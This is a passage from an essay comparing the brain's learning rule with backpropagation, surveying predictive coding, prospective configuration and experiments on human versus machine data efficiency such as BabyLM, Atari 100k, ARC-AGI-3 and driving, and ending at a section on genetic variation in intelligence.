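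Little evidence supports those figures, and a longer algorithm is not necessarily better. Backpropagation fits in about a kilobyte, so the best learning rule might be much shorter than the genome. Legg's theorem implies that some patterns require a learner more complex than any genome could specify, but it does not imply that these patterns are useful.

Machines have a clearer advantage in passing on what they have learned. A developer can copy all of a trained model's weights into the next model, whereas parents cannot copy their synapses into a child, so every generation has to learn to read again. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, over 2,500 times the capacity of the human genome. Copying spreads the training compute across every copy without improving the learning rule. The compute per capable system could therefore fall far below that of a human lifetime, even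 if nobody ever finds a better rule than the brain's.

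## Theory and experiments on the brain's learning rule

Nobody knows what the brain's learning rule is, and *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* describes identifying it as an open challenge. Neuroscientists can record thousands of neurons at once, but they cannot watch large numbers of synapses change strength. Researchers can still propose rules that neurons could plausibly follow and compare them with backpropagation, which trains nearly all of today's AI. Machines may already have the better rule if the brain uses a rough version of backpropagation. But if the brain's rule is superior, engineers could copy it and improve AI without new chips.

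### Credit assignment

When a tennis player serves into the net, only a minority of her synapses contributed to the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections to change, and whether to strengthen or weaken them. The most obvious method is to alter one connection, try again and keep the change if the result improves. A network with a billion connections would need a billion trials to test each one once. Backpropagation works out which way to change every connection with about as much computation as three trials.

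Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. In their small model, an input neuron for the sight of the river connects to one hidden neuron, which connects to two output neurons, one for sound and one for smell. Every connection has a weight of 1. If each neuron multiplies its input by the weight, seeing the river (an input of 1) produces an activity of 1 in the hidden neuron and both output neurons. One day the bear smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury, so the correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

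Backpropagation starts at the outputs, where sound is too high by 1 and smell is correct. For each connection into an output, it multiplies that output's error by the hidden neuron's activity, which gives 1 for the sound connection and 0 for the smell connection. It then sends the errors back through the same weights to calculate the hidden neuron's share of the error, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Multiplying this by the input's activity gives 1 for the first connection. Finally, it lowers each weight by a fraction of its result. If the fraction is 0.2, the weights of the first connection and the sound connection both fall to 0.8.

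The next time the bear sees the river, its expectation of sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is an improvement. But its expectation of salmon has also fallen, to 0.8, although the salmon was there. Further learning would correct this side effect, which Song and colleagues call interference.

### Why neurons can't do this exactly

Backpropagation adjusts the first connection using the error at the sound output and the weight of the connection in between. A real synapse can respond to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps to a chemical reward signal that spreads through a whole region. But it has no obvious access to the strength of a synapse further along.

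Synapses also carry impulses in only one direction. To send errors back, the brain would need a second set of connections whose weights kept matching the first set's as the brain learned. But *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* recounts that Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward weights with fixed random ones, and their networks still learned. This worked because the forward weights gradually came into rough agreement with the random ones.

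The timing of backpropagation is harder to reconcile with biology. A computer passes the input forward, stores every artificial neuron's activity, and then stops to send the errors back, whereas neurons in the brain receive new input all the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has said there is no convincing evidence that the cortex stores activity for a backward pass, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) repeats his point.

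### Approximations to backpropagation

In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed that the cortex could get most of backpropagation's benefit without sending errors as a separate kind of signal. Feedback connections would push each neuron's activity slightly towards a better value, and the difference between its activity with and without the push would determine how its synapses change. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, published in 2026, develops this idea into a model with dedicated error neurons. The model learns continuously, without separate phases, and behaves like backpropagation when the feedback is weak.

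Hinton's forward-forward algorithm has no backward pass. The network processes a real example and then a false one, such as a picture with the wrong label, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that the layer is more active for the real one. According to *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024), the algorithm performs about as well as backpropagation on some small problems but worse in large models.

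In predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons represent the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. The neurons adjust their activity to reduce the errors in both their own layer and the next. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the error at the receiving end, so it needs only local information. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed that such a network can approximate backpropagation. Later work usually tried to improve the approximation by letting the correct answer influence the outputs only very weakly or briefly.

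### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues argue that this effort was a mistake, because predictive coding can learn better when it departs from backpropagation. They fix the outputs at the correct answer and let the rest of the network settle before changing any weights. They call this prospective configuration, because the neurons first move towards the activity they should have after learning.

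In the bear's network, the river and the smell each pull the hidden neuron's activity toward 1 and the silence pulls it toward 0, so it settles at the average, 2/3. This drop makes the smell prediction too low, so the network strengthens the smell connection to compensate. The table compares one update under each rule, with the step size for prospective configuration (about 0.51) chosen so that both rules correct the sound prediction by the same amount.

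| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What the bear experienced | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After one backpropagation update | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one prospective update | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Backpropagation computes the best direction for an extremely small step. With larger steps, changes in one layer disrupt changes in another, so a rule that accounts for this can do better. Backpropagation is therefore not an upper limit on how well a network can learn, whatever learning rule the brain uses.

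Song and colleagues tested both rules on problems that resemble an animal's, mostly using small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories:

- When the network updated its weights after every picture, prospective configuration learned faster and reached a lower error. Backpropagation relied more on averaging over batches of pictures.
- When training switched between two sets of five categories every four updates, prospective configuration forgot less and relearned faster.
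- When the team periodically shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs, prospective configuration adapted much faster. This was one of its largest advantages.
- In networks with 15 layers and only 60 training pictures per category, its error fell faster, and its lead was larger in deeper networks.
- On three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it earned more reward.

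It also did better in a network trained on small colour photographs. But all these networks were tiny by current standards. The team gave the standard clothing network 32 neurons in each hidden layer because much larger networks exceed 95% accuracy under either rule, which leaves little difference to measure. AI developers usually train networks with plenty of spare capacity, so the advantage may matter less to them.

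Prospective configuration also takes more computation than backpropagation. The network typically needed about 60 rounds of settling for each update, and each round takes roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic of a backpropagation update, so one update takes about 40 times as much. On an ordinary computer, a learner that needed half as many examples would still use about 20 times the computation. Song and colleagues point to a variant that changes the weights during settling and runs about as fast as backpropagation. They also point to analog hardware, in which the settling would happen physically, as it would in a brain.

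Their evidence that the brain works this way comes from simulations of earlier experiments. In one, people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded, and the better option occasionally changed. Brain scans suggested that when a choice went unrewarded, people also raised their estimate of the option they had not chosen. A four-neuron network reproduced this when it learned by prospective configuration but not when it learned by backpropagation. The result is suggestive, but a four-neuron network is far simpler than the cortex, and psychologists had already explained such findings with more abstract models in which people infer a hidden state of the world.

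### Brain-like rules at larger scale

Predictive coding has worked poorly in deep networks, partly because the error signal fades as it passes through the layers. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 15 hidden layers on 100,000 small photographs and came close to backpropagation's accuracy. Another team has trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple pictures of digits and clothing.

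Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their ten-layer network left the right category out of its five best guesses for 13.23% of test photographs, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, had an error rate of 15.3%.

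This result is impressive for a rule of this kind, but it is not evidence for prospective configuration, because Kerjan and colleagues nudged the outputs only very slightly towards and away from the correct answer, which makes the weight changes nearly the same as backpropagation's. They also tried moving the outputs directly towards the answer, which is closer to Song's method. This version did about as well on an easier set of photographs but clearly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet, apparently because it does not allow a choice of error measure. Across their experiments, the error measure and the number of pictures per update affected accuracy more than whether they used their rule or backpropagation.

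The best large-scale result for a brain-like rule comes from closely imitating backpropagation, and it is still slightly worse than backpropagation itself. The advantages that Song and colleagues found have yet to appear at this scale, let alone in a language model. This could be because researchers have spent decades making backpropagation fast on digital chips and have worked far less on its rivals.

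### Hinton's case for backpropagation

For 50 years, Hinton thought making AI more like the brain would improve it, but he changed his mind in spring 2023. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion he attributed to the model behind ChatGPT. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it has a "much better learning algorithm". On those figures, each of GPT-4's connections holds tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as a synapse.

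The figures are rough, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and many synapses control movement or process vision. But the brain seems to store little per synapse. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated that an adult's knowledge would fit into 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. Even 100 gigabytes is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

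Storing knowledge compactly is different from learning it efficiently. Language models read vastly more text than any person. If a model reads 10,000 times as much as a person and ends up knowing 300 times as much, it has learned only 3% as much per word. Byrnes quotes a commenter who suggests that the brain may even store knowledge less compactly as a tradeoff for learning from little data.

At a 2023 panel held by CBMM, a centre at MIT that studies intelligence, Hinton argued that it was unfair to compare an undergraduate's data efficiency with that of a network that starts from nothing. If the student is compared with a trained language model on a new task, he said, the difference in how much data they need is much smaller. He is right that priors confuse the comparison. But a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt does so without changing its weights, so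 backpropagation is not doing the learning. The model's success shows that backpropagation can produce a good prior from a huge amount of text, but it is little evidence of how much text a better learning rule would have needed.

In the abstract of CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, Hinton also argues that identical digital copies of a model can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so a thousand copies can process a thousand times as much data in an hour as one. This is a large practical advantage over people, but it comes from exact copying and does not reduce the number of examples needed. Hinton's case is therefore strongest for a higher ceiling on how much can be learned. Backpropagation can learn from more experience than a person could get in many lifetimes, and nobody has shown that a brain-like rule could do the same.

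### Weight sharing

Machines can also use one set of weights in many places. In a convolutional network, an edge anywhere in a picture helps train the shared edge detector. A picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high contains about 10,000 overlapping patches. If learning to detect edges took a million patches, a shared detector could get them from 100 pictures. With 10,000 separate detectors, each covering one spot, it would take a million pictures. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring patches are similar. Transformers, the networks behind language models, apply the same weights to every word in a passage.

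The cortex apparently cannot do this, because each weight is a physical synapse and there is no known way to copy its strength to another place. Byrnes points out that the first visual area, V1, has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling a tiny part of the view. If they all detect edges, each has to learn to do so separately.

Experiments on practice partly support him. In 1991 Avi Karni and Dov Sagi found that volunteers who learned to spot a pattern in one part of their visual field did not carry the skill over to other parts. But in 2008 Lu-Qi Xiao and colleagues found that some such skills do transfer if people also practise a different task in the new location, so the brain has at least a partial substitute for sharing.

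The handicap is probably small for learning to detect edges. The columns all learn at once, and a baby who moves its eyes three times a second gives each column about 12 million new views in its first three months. The handicap should matter more for rare sights, although people can turn their eyes to bring almost anything to the centre of their vision. A reader does this with each word in turn and uses much the same synapses each time, so the brain shares weights over time even if it can't share them across space.

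In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell accepts that weight sharing is difficult or impossible for the brain, and says this makes the brain's data efficiency more impressive. But a machine with the brain's learning rule could add weight sharing and learn from less data. It is unclear how much this would help outside vision. Visual cortex makes up only about 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes gives no equally clear example for the rest.

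### Does similarity show efficiency?

Cannell thinks brains and trained networks are both near a common optimum. Besides the edge detectors found in V1, he cites networks that, like the visual cortex, developed two separate processing streams and areas specialised for particular categories. He argues that evolution and engineering are very different processes, so a design that both arrive at under similar constraints is probably efficient.

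That is a reasonable argument about the finished visual system, but the theory of sparse coding, which Cannell cites, implies that the resemblance may come from the images it learns from. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that looked for ways to describe natural scenes with only a few features at a time. It found edge detectors like those in V1 without labels or a deep network trained by backpropagation. If very different learning rules lead to the same features, we can't use the features to tell which rule was efficient.

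The experiments by Song and colleagues show the same thing more directly. A predictive coding network and an ordinary network with the same weights make identical predictions, but they can need different numbers of examples and very different amounts of computation to reach those weights. Examining only the finished networks would therefore not show which had learned faster.

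## Experiments comparing how people and machines learn

Researchers have compared how fast people and machines learn by giving both the same task and counting how much experience each needed. To isolate the effect of the learning algorithm, they would also have to control for hardware, priors and data, and no experiment so far has controlled for all three. Most control for one, which shows how much the gap between people and machines shrinks when that factor is held equal.

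### A video game with the objects disguised

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how people learn a game when they can't use some of their prior knowledge. Forty people played a simple platform game without instructions and finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid which things were ladders or enemies, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning program that sought out unfamiliar situations took about 4 million actions on either version. The new textures didn't slow it down because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or enemies.

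The disguise therefore cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The team then built a larger game, with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
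| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous objects look pleasant, useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Very general assumptions mattered most. People explore things that stand out from the background, and they expect things that look alike to behave alike. Losing either assumption slowed players more than losing the knowledge that keys open doors. When every clue was hidden, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the team raised the pay to encourage them to keep playing.

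To check whether the disguised games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave the program disguised versions of the small game. It did about as well as before on most of them, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. They attributed the slowdown to weight sharing in the program's convolutional network, so even a machine that learns "from scratch" starts with a few assumptions.

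Visual priors may account for roughly one of the three orders of magnitude in the gap. Hiding all the clues made people about 11 times slower. If the small game had slowed them as much, they would have needed about 33,000 actions, still 120 times fewer than the program.

The other two are not entirely due to the algorithm. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the team also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found their own game extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program also dates from 2018, and later ones need much less experience.

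Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried the reverse in 2021 by giving priors to a machine. Their program, EMPA, started with the assumption that a game contains objects, agents, physical rules and goals. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did. However, it received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, so it didn't have to identify the objects itself. Even so, the two experiments are good evidence that priors are a large part of why people learn new games so fast.

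Priors can also hurt performance. In another of Dubey's games, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### A child's share of words

The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that large language models receive roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He suggested that children might make up the difference with knowledge they already have, with what they see and hear alongside the words, and with conversation. The gap has since grown. A twelve-year-old has heard or read about 100 million words, while Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one and averages about three-quarters of a word, so Qwen 3 received about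 270,000 times as much language.

The BabyLM challenge tests how much text a language model needs. Since 2023, researchers entering it have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

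*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on a grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models come close to a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training on about 100,000 times less text therefore lowers scores on this test only slightly. Companies train on trillions of words mainly because models also learn facts, programming and much else from the same text.

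The small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children rarely hear examples that would teach them this, yet they get it right. One model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a benchmark of these disputed constructions and barely beat guessing on questions. Training on 50 million words did not help with the questions. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

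Bazin and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether a learner without built-in assumptions about language can acquire grammar from a child's input. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who include organisers of the challenge, are more positive. They say its first round showed that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet through human-like mechanisms. The two groups mostly differ over which tests matter. The models' data efficiency is now close to a child's on common grammar but not on rare constructions.

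The word limit also doesn't make the data fully equal, because models may train on the same text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers once defended this repetition by arguing that people can go back over their memories, but nobody knows how much children do this. The kind of text seems to matter surprisingly little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently.

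The challenge's rules cap words and repetitions but not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Even so, the models use very little computation. Charpentier and colleagues describe a version of GPT-BERT with about 120 million weights that processes 1.6 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. At the usual six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to about 1.2e18 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses about 1.6e23 FLOP in five years, over 100,000 times as much. The child also learns to walk, see and get along with people, but even if only 1% of the brain's computation went into grammar, the model would have used about a thousand times less.

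That makes backpropagation's use of compute look impressive, at least for common grammar. But children can learn a new task from a few examples, and BabyLM models can't reliably do this when given examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the circuits for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly twenty to forty times the challenge's limit. Hinton says that a trained language model learns new tasks from little data, but today's methods produce that ability only with far more text than a child hears.

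The fourth round is under way. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, which may show whether the earlier results depended on English. The organisers have also moved training with images into the main tracks.

### What a child sees

Words are only a small part of a child's data. The optic nerve carries an estimated 10 million bits per second, so a child receives about 2e15 bits of visual data in the 2e8 seconds it spends awake before the age of twelve. Forty trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bits each, contain about 1.6e14 bits. By this count, the child has had about 12 times as much data as a language model trained on that text.

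This comparison makes the machine look better than it should. One moment of vision is much like the next, so most of those bits repeat what the child has already seen. More importantly, people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason about as well as anyone else, though they receive hardly any of this data. The amount of visual data therefore can't be the main reason people need so few words. Sight may still help children learn what particular words mean.

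In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on recordings from a single child, who wore a head-mounted camera now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The team used 61 hours of video, containing about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 snippets of speech, nearly all from the adults around him. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. It learned to give similar codes to frames and words that occurred together, and different codes to those that didn't.

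The team then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video. It picked the frame that matched the word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. On photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, which looked quite different from the video, the new network scored only about 35%.

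The footage covers about 1% of the child's waking hours, so the network had much less data than he did. It also learned much less: the main test covered 22 categories, while many two-year-olds can say a couple of hundred words and put them together. Vong's result is good evidence that a general learning rule, without special priors, can start to connect words with things from footage of ordinary family life. The result doesn't show whether the child or the network learned faster, because nobody gave the child the same test at the same stage.

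### Two hours of Atari

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but it needed about 38 days of play for each. For comparison, the company hired a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours. Researchers later turned this into a contest called Atari 100k, in which a program may take only 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 means the program did no better than random play, and 1 means it matched the tester.

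In 2021 EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, became the first program to beat the tester on this budget, with an average of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. Its designers calculated that it did about as well as DeepMind's earlier program while using 1/500 as much data. In 2024 EfficientZero V2 raised the average to 2.43 and the median to 1.29.

Results vary widely between games, which the averages don't show. EfficientZero V2 beats the tester in 15 of the 26. In Crazy Climber, where the player scores steadily by climbing, it gets about 112,000 points to his 36,000. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are rare, it gets about 100 to his 70,000. It generally does well when points come often and quick reactions matter, and badly when a player has to explore for a long time without feedback on its progress. Dubey's experiment suggests that people do better in games of the second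 kind because they can guess what they are supposed to do, for example as a detective.

EfficientZero reduces the real experience it needs by simulating additional moves. It learns to predict how the game will respond to each action, and before every real move it uses those predictions to simulate about 50 moves. During training, it also returns to stored positions and searches again from each, using its improved predictions. With its published settings, it simulates billions of moves in total while making 100,000 real ones.

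Whether those simulated moves should count as data depends on the question. For a robot that could break its arm, only real moves matter. For a comparison with people, it would help to know how much people rehearse too. Sleeping rats replay recent routes in the hippocampus, faster than they ran them, and people go over games in their heads. But a player presumably doesn't consciously try out 50 moves between button presses.

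Training takes about seven hours per game on four gaming graphics cards, which could do at most about 3.6e18 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain does about 7e18 FLOP in two hours, but the low end of his range is only 7e16, about fifty times less than the cards' maximum. Most of a player's brain is also busy with tasks such as breathing, sitting up and understanding speech, so the brain could easily use less computation than the cards to learn the game.

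*Bigger, Better, Faster*, a 2023 paper by Max Schwarzer and colleagues, describes a program that roughly matched the tester without imagining moves. It did so by using a larger network and updating it eight times for every action, which also replaces experience with computation.

The Atari results are the best experimental evidence that machines can use data better than people do. After the same amount of play, the machine beat the human tester on the typical game, even though the tester had a lifetime of prior knowledge. But researchers have been adjusting algorithms on these same games for over a decade, which gives the programs a kind of inherited prior knowledge too. Two hours is also a short time for a person, who would have kept improving with more practice. And Atari games are very simple environments, so success at them is little evidence of how well a machine would learn chemistry.

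### New letters and new games

Giving machines tasks they have never seen is one way to stop them from relying on earlier practice. Brenden Lake and colleagues did this in 2015 with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They showed people one example of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for a program that Lake's team had designed, and 8% for the best neural network in the comparison.

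Both the people and the program learned each character from one example, but their prior knowledge differed. Lake's program assumed that people draw characters as sequences of pen strokes, and it had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common. The volunteers had been reading and writing since childhood. The Omniglot experiment therefore showed that a machine can learn from a single example if someone gives it the right assumptions, but not whether a general algorithm could have found those assumptions as quickly as a child does.

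*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a harder test of the same kind, a collection of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier. The games use only ideas that the designers think people share from early in life, such as objects, basic geometry, simple physics and that some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

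The designers also check that the games differ from each other. If one program can solve two games and is less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games are probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a new method on the benchmark, 25 of the games are public. The organisers keep 55 for their own tests and another 55 for competitions.

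The score depends on how many actions the machine takes. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions people typically needed on their first attempt by the number the machine needed, then square the result. If people took 20 actions and the machine took 40, it gets 25% of the credit, and if it took 100, it gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones earn nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes internal computation as having "zero cost", so computing for longer before a move doesn't lower the machine's score.

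When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A player who finished every level with 26% more actions than people take would get about the same score as GPT-6 Astra. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view.

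The number of new observations a machine needs in an unfamiliar game has therefore fallen in six months from hopelessly many to roughly as many as a person needs. That overturns the claim that AI systems built on neural networks can't learn new things from little data. But it is weak evidence about their learning algorithm, because the models have already trained on a large part of the world's text and code, and probably on puzzles too. The paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code of the earlier ARC puzzles without having been told it, which suggests that it had seen those puzzles in training. A company could also generate thousands of practice games in the style of the public ones.

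The difference between the harnesses supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both tests, so the extra 37 percentage points cannot be explained by the method that trained those weights, but can be explained by better notes and memory.

The limit on priors also affects people and machines differently. People see coloured shapes, which their visual systems sort into objects at once. Machines receive a grid of 4,096 numbers from the games, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that their performance depends on perception rather than planning. If so, some of the early failures came from trouble recognising objects, similar to the trouble Dubey's players had when the objects were disguised.

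### Thirty hours of driving lessons

A teenager can learn to drive in about thirty hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's software has driven about 10 billion under its customers' supervision. If the teenager covers 900 miles during lessons, Waymo's cars have driven more than 200,000 times as far. People often cite figures like these as evidence that the brain has a far better learning algorithm.

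The usual reply is that the teenager has been learning for eighteen years. That is about 100,000 waking hours, of which the lessons make up only 0.03%. Long before the first lesson, she knew how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means. On this view, the lessons resemble fine-tuning, the short extra training for a model that has already learned a great deal.

Machines would probably still need more driving practice than teenagers even if they had a teenager's earlier experience, which supports the view that the brain's algorithm is better. If a general-purpose learning program using any known algorithm could become a competent driver from the equivalent of 18 years of video, books and time in virtual worlds, followed by thirty hours on the road, some company would presumably have built one, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

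That argument holds the data constant but not the hardware. The network that steers a car has to fit inside it, and Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of skill, so one small enough to fit in a car needs more miles of driving. To match the teenager, a company might need a computer far too big for a car, even with a perfectly good algorithm. The thought experiment also leaves out the teenager's inherited priors.

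Human drivers and self-driving cars are also held to different standards. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, and society tolerates this because they improve. A company whose self-driving cars drove like new teenage drivers would soon go out of business. Rare dangers take many miles to encounter, so most of the extra data used to train self-driving cars may go toward turning a passable driver into a very safe one.

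I would not conclude from driving that the brain's learning rule is hundreds of thousands of times better, or that it is no better.

 

Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give a large general model as much experience as a child gets and then thirty hours of driving practice.

### How much remains for the algorithm

The table shows what each comparison controls and how large a gap is left.

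| Comparison | Priors | Data | Computation | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised video game | Partly removed from people | Counted | Not controlled | Roughly 100-fold in people's favour, against a 2018 program |
| BabyLM | Not controlled | Same number of words, with up to ten passes | Not capped | Small for common grammar, large for rare constructions |
| One child's head camera | Not controlled | A small sample of the child's own | Not controlled | Unknown, since the child took no matching test |
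| Atari 100k | Favour people | Equal hours of play | Not capped | None on the typical game, very large where rewards are rare |
| Omniglot | Knowledge of pen strokes built into the program | One example each | Not controlled | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Restricted by the design of the games, but not equal | Actions counted | Free | Little or none for the best system |
| Driving | Not controlled | Very unequal | Limited by the car's computer | Impossible to estimate |

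The headline gaps of five orders of magnitude shrink greatly under even partial controls. The learning algorithm could explain a remaining gap of anywhere from nothing to about a hundredfold, and the upper figure still includes the effect of priors that Dubey's team could not remove. Rare grammar and long exploration are the clearest cases where people may have a better learning algorithm, though inherited knowledge could explain both.

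Machines' wins are better evidence than their losses of how far learning algorithms could surpass the brain. When a machine with weaker priors matches a person on equal data, as EfficientZero did, a learner more data-efficient than the brain must be possible for that task. But none of these comparisons controls for computation, so a machine that needs less data may still use far more operations than the brain to learn the same thing.

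## Differences between people as evidence of headroom

Some people learn mathematics much faster than others in the same classroom, and get much further. The students' brains all use about 20 watts and grew from nearly the same genome. The physicist Stephen Hsu notes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that two people's DNA differs at about one position in 1,000, compared with one in 100 between humans and chimpanzees. If such small genetic differences greatly affect what a brain can learn, the typical brain cannot be at the limit for its hardware, and other small changes might improve it further.

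This argument only works if people differ a lot in how well they learn, not just in what they have had the chance to learn. Even then, it shows only the minimum headroom above a typical brain. The limit could be far above the best human learners or just above them.

### Brain size and genes

People with bigger brains tend to get slightly higher IQ scores. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. The square of that correlation is about 0.06, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Much of the rest could come from differences in wiring, learning and experience.

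Genes explain more. Hsu lists 87 pairs of identical twins who grew up apart, whose IQs had a correlation of 0.77. For unrelated children adopted into the same family, the correlation was only 0.05. He concludes that genes probably account for more than half of the variation in IQ among people who grow up in good conditions, though much less where poverty or poor schooling holds some people back.

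The genes may affect scores without acting on the brain's learning rule. A child who finds reading slightly easier may read far more, and a small genetic advantage can then grow into a large difference in knowledge. Average scores also rose by as much as 30 points in some countries over the twentieth century, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Schooling and nutrition can evidently raise scores a lot while the learning rule stays the same.

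Genome-wide studies compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find the variants responsible for differences in intelligence. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and found 205 relevant regions of the genome, but their results predicted only about 5% of the variation in intelligence in new groups. Another study that year, which used the education records of 1.1 million people, predicted 7% to 10%. Each common variant has a tiny effect, and some of the predictive power comes from the homes that parents provide.

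Rare mutations can do much more damage. A fault in any one of more than a thousand genes can cause intellectual disability. In 2016 Andrea Ganna and colleagues found that people in the general population with more rare, damaging mutations in important genes also tended to have slightly less education. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, partly because natural selection cannot remove those whose effects are so small that random genetic drift outweighs it.

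If mutations like these cause much of the variation, the variation is weaker evidence of headroom than it seems. Suppose ten cars of the same model each have different faults. Comparing their speeds would show how much the faults matter, but not how much faster a better design could go. Similarly, a person without harmful mutations would have an undamaged version of the existing brain.

### Hsu's extrapolation

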